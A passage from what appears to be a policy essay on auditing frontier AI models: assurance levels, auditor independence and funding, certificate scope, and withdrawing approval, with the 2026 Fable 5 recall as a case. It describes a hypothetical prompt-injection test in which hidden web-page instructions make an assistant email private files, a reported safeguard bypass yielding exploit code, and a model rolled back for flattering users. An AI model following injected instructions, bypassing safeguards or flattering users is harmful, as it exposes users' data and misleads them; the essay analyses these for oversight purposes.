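| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, with authority to look into any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Payment from a source other than the developer |
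| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring of training and deployment. AAL-4 is meant to catch a developer that is actively cheating, and could one day support a treaty between rival states.

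Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. The cost figures are rough estimates.

The levels would help relying parties most by making it harder to present a short, shallow test as a full audit. They would do less to make auditors willing to withdraw approval. Only from AAL-3 up must someone other than the developer pay for the audit, so developers could keep paying for every audit at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels now achievable. At AAL-1 the auditor also accepts most of what the company says without checking it, which gives the auditor an excuse if the company lied.

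### The rules on independence

Several rules would apply more widely than the payment rule. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the developer they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and their fees should not depend on the result. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent developer employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties.

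Standard contracts would make certifier shopping harder, because a developer couldn't bargain for an auditor that would accept less access. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This is one of the plan's most useful ideas for withdrawing approval, because refusal is easy to prove, as the chemical distributors' association found.

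The plan also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to police financial auditors. The new body would inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their credentials. Several governments could appoint members to its board so that no single government controlled it.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rules of this kind don't solve the main problem, because an auditor whose fee is fixed may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report. They want research on other ways to pay auditors, and progress towards them by the end of 2026. The options include payment by insurers, pools of money run by a regulator, charges on business customers and a levy on the industry, but they don't choose among these because there is so little evidence.

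### Who else could pay

A levy of 0.1% of revenue looks affordable. It would raise at least $5 million a year, roughly the cost of an AAL-3 audit, from each developer with revenue above $5 billion. Developers would still pay for audits, but none could choose which auditor received its share.

Anthropic has proposed pooled or public funding and licensed evaluators, which would reduce its influence over its auditors. But pooling works only if the developers don't control the pool. If they sat on the committee that renewed grants, an evaluator would have to please all of them. Licensing would set a minimum standard and give the state a licence it could revoke. It could also reduce the number of auditors, when there are already too few.

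European proposals rely more on the state. In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface urged the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the EU and its member states to support them through grants and competitions. Public money makes an auditor less dependent on its client but more dependent on a government, which may want its national champions to look safe. A mix of funding sources would reduce both risks. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for other funding because many assessors are small enough for direct dependence on one AI company to threaten their objectivity.

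Funding also doesn't determine what the auditor examines. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring software, which seems too narrow to have changed much. Even a fully independent auditor with a narrow assignment would never see the evidence that might justify withdrawing approval, and the developer could still show the auditor's report to a court.

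The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts more weight on government. Its November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is about SB 53, the California law under which frontier developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and the report concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Officials don't risk losing a client when they find a false claim, but they need experts, who may leave for industry. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, who also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has moved to OpenAI. Another contributor has moved to California's emergency services office.

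### How the safeguards have fared elsewhere

| Safeguard proposed for AI | Closest evidence from other industries | How much it supports the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer pays | The Gujarat trial, where central payment was part of a package that cut false reports by about 80% | Strongly, though nobody tested payment alone |
| A second auditor repeats part of the work | Backchecks in Gujarat, and state checks that exposed what hospital accreditors had missed | Strongly for finding errors |
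| Auditors rotate or wait before changing sides | Supply-chain audits, where returning auditors reported fewer violations | Moderately for rotation, and only indirectly for cooling-off periods |
| Auditors don't sell consulting to clients | Research linking lucrative extra services to leniency | Moderately |
| An overseer can remove auditors | Quick removals by browser makers, but a six-year struggle over ACICS | Moderately, if the overseer can act without long delays |
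| No client supplies more than 10–15% of fees | A common rule in other professions | Weakly, because common use doesn't show that it works |
| Auditors disclose shares and other ties | Disclosure rules in finance | Weakly for changing auditors' behaviour, though readers can discount a report |

The plan's main independence rules don't include random assignment, which was central to the Gujarat trial. AAL-4 comes closest with its "independently selected" teams. Without random assignment, developers would keep choosing their own auditors for years. A regulator could start more modestly by choosing one of three qualified auditors for each developer and fixing the assignment for two or three years. The auditor would then lose nothing by being harsh during the term and little afterward, because the developer wouldn't choose the next auditor.

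Repeating part of an audit may be easier to introduce. A second team could repeat a tenth of the tests instead of all of them, and the first auditor wouldn't know which tenth.

### What California's fee rule leaves in place

SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer still pays the IVO and decides whom to hire next year. Suppose an IVO earns $1 million whatever it finds, and expects a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report and 40% after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs it an expected $500,000 of next year's fees, even though the contract complies with the ban.

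Developers can also reward a friendly auditor without paying it a higher fee, for example with early access to a new model or more free credits. When the state agency writes its rules, it could treat these favours as conflicts of interest that put an IVO's designation at risk. It could also require IVOs to disclose any credits they receive and to report when a developer drops them after an unfavourable assessment. Outsiders could then see any pattern of rewards or dismissals, though a developer could still choose a lenient auditor.

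## How could approval be withdrawn from a model already in use?

An auditor can withdraw its approval of an AI model, but it can't switch the model off. The developer can, and a government may be able to order the developer to do so. In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time, acting on a report from another company's researchers. The model had no certificate to withdraw, and it was back on the market within three weeks.

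### What a certificate could cover

A certificate could cover one version of a model, a system built around it, or the company that developed it. The choice matters because people rarely use a model on its own. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's), filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tools such as web search.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for later changes to these parts. A developer can relax a filter, add a tool or send some users' requests to a different model without changing the model that the auditor tested. The audit's findings may then no longer be accurate for the product, even if they are still accurate for the model.

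An AI product's safety depends on the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A certifier who assessed only the model would have rated the two products as equally safe.

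| What the certificate covers | What withdrawal would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | End approval of every product that uses it | Ignores filters, tools and system prompts |
| One deployed system | End approval of that product only | Misses the developer's other models, including unreleased ones |
| The company | Cast doubt on all its products at once | Too drastic a response to one faulty product |

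Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, which could catch a riskier version of a model made for one customer or for internal research. But a single certificate for the whole company would be hard to withdraw, because an auditor that found a fault in one product would also have to withdraw approval from the sound ones. A scheme could audit the whole company but issue a separate certificate for each deployed system.

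Each certificate would also need to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. Brundage and colleagues propose downgrading it automatically when one of these conditions changes materially, which would spare the auditor a decision that might lose it a client. But they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should count. Too high a threshold would leave certificates in place that no longer describe the product, while too low a threshold would trigger downgrades so often that customers would ignore them.

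### An email tool that leaks files

Suppose an auditor certifies an AI office assistant in March. The certificate covers one version of the model, its filters, and tools for reading web pages and a user's files. In May, the developer adds a tool for sending email and reports the change. The auditor extends the certificate to the new tool for 60 days while it runs tests.

In June, the auditor hides instructions in 200 web pages and asks the assistant to read the pages. In 12 cases (6%), the assistant follows the instructions and emails a private file to a stranger. The model may have been just as easy to fool in March, but it had no way to send the file then.

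The auditor now has to grade the fault. Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and they would work here with small changes:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does the technique allow?
- How much effort does an attack take?
- How easily can other people learn the technique?

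The auditor grades the fault as major because hiding text in a web page is easy and the technique is well known. The fault requires the email tool, so the auditor can remove that tool from the certificate and leave the rest in force. The next step depends on the developer.

| Day | If the developer cooperates | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor confirms the fault in the version customers use and reports it to the developer | The same |
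| 1 | The developer switches off the email tool, and the auditor removes it from the certificate | The auditor suspends the whole certificate |
| 2 | The auditor updates a public register, and the developer tells business customers without describing the attack | The auditor publishes the suspension and tells business customers itself |
| 12 | Last day to appeal to people who took no part in the test | The same, with the suspension in force during any appeal |
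| 30 | The developer submits a repaired tool for testing | The auditor withdraws the certificate |

These deadlines are much shorter than the normal six-month limit on suspensions in ISO's rules, because a software company can switch off a tool in hours. Fixed dates also make it harder for the auditor to keep granting extensions to a client it doesn't want to lose. Removing one tool puts less of the auditor's income at risk than withdrawing the whole certificate, so the auditor is more likely to do it.

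Restoring approval can require thousands of tests. If the repaired assistant resists 200 new attacks, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, the assistant would leak up to 150 files a day if users came across 10,000 such pages daily. The auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The attacks also have to be new, because the developer may have trained the model to resist the old ones.

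### Who could enforce a withdrawal

If the developer ignores the withdrawal, the auditor can do little more than publish it. Business customers could do more if their contracts let them stop paying when a certificate lapses. Most individual users would never hear about the withdrawal. Insurers could make their cover conditional on a valid certificate, which would leave the developer to pay for any harm during a suspension. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments add audit requirements to their purchasing rules, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence.

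Cloud companies might have more influence than any of these. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. If all three refused to host models without a valid certificate, they would have some of the power browser makers have over the issuers of website certificates. But the cloud companies earn money when customers use the models, and Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. A developer could also still sell directly to customers, and then only a government could stop those sales.

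### The model that the US government pulled

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it complied by shutting off both models for everyone.

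Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

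Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It argued that developers would have to stop releasing new models if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall. But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that the government would have had a reason to act if users could easily get round Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. The dispute is therefore about how much this bypass exposed, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

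The models came back in stages. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

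A good certifier would also have limited access, waited for a repair, tested it and restored approval in stages. But it would have told the client at the start what was wrong, and had a standard to apply. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

The government handled OpenAI's next model even less formally. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that when the limits ended in July, a White House official denied giving OpenAI any approval and said none was necessary. A developer would find it hard to appeal against such limits, because there is no official decision to challenge.

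Italy's data protection authority prompted OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in 2023 over concerns about privacy and age checks. Developers also reverse releases on their own, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made the model too flattering.

### Amodei's case for a power to reverse releases

Two days before the order reached his company, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have aviation-style power to block or reverse releases. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

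Anthropic (2026) published a more cautious framework alongside the essay. It offers lawmakers several options, including one in which a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

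The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court. If the danger was imminent, it could act first, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own judgment of the risk. That rule would probably have blocked the June order, since Amazon's researchers were not Fable's independent evaluators. But it would also make the agency depend on evaluators who may be afraid of losing access to the developer. If an evaluator played down a danger, the agency could challenge the evaluator's independence or access, but it couldn't act on the danger.

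The strongest objection is that officials could use this power to reward friends and punish critics. A lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE called the government's control over releases a "power grab", according to The National (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the Fable order as a significant escalation in "the politicization of AI". Anthropic's case readily invited this suspicion, because the company had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Written reasons and a court hearing would make favouritism easier to challenge, but a developer could still lose weeks of sales before it won.

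David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warnings that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same limits. The first warning applies mainly to approval before release. A power to reverse releases would create a queue only if developers also needed permission for every new tool or filter. Kahn answers the second by noting that China already has stricter rules than the US on labelling AI content, but this is only a partial answer because labelling rules are a much smaller burden than a power to stop a release.

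Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei replies that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies. The framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These thresholds protect start-ups, but they wouldn't stop the largest developers from shaping the tests to suit themselves.

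Amodei himself raises another objection, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. OpenAI's rival proposal would give regulators less power, since its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would limit the damage from a mistaken judgment, but it would also let a developer release a model that had failed its evaluation.

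### Customers who depend on the model

The Fable shutdown probably did little harm to businesses because most had not yet built the model into their products, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. A shutdown a year after release could stop customer service, software development and security work on the same day. The British government is reportedly studying how much losing access to frontier models would harm the country, partly because of the Fable order. Some allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access to it.

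A developer may not be free to switch a model off. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. If an auditor withdrew approval from such a system, the developer might need permission from the government, its customer, to switch it off.

Certificates could require developers to plan for withdrawal, for example by keeping an older certified model ready to take over. For less urgent problems, such as poor record-keeping, an auditor could follow the browser makers' example and end approval for new customers first. That wouldn't be safe for a fault like the email tool's leak, which would keep harming existing customers while the tool stayed in use.

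### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't take them back. The UK AI Security Institute warns that such releases can spread harmful abilities irreversibly and that users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply.

Withdrawal could still lead cloud companies to stop hosting the model and businesses to stop using it, but it would not affect a criminal who has a copy. An auditor should therefore test open weights before release, with the safeguards removed, and approve them only if the model would be acceptable in that state. This test is much stricter than the one for hosted models, and many companies would oppose it. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes an industry letter against "premature restrictions on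 open models", whose 77 signatories included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer doesn't need a certificate to use its own model internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks are.

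OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face attack supports the point about internal models, since the models responsible were unreleased.

Rules based on sales or releases can miss models that a developer uses only internally. The US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, which excludes purely internal use. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on the risks of internal use, but it doesn't make clear whether the government could stop that use. A company-wide certificate would formally cover internal models, but a developer that lost it could keep running them.

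So far, developers have decided for themselves when to stop. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added new controls. An outside auditor could have recommended the same pause, but OpenAI would have been free to refuse.
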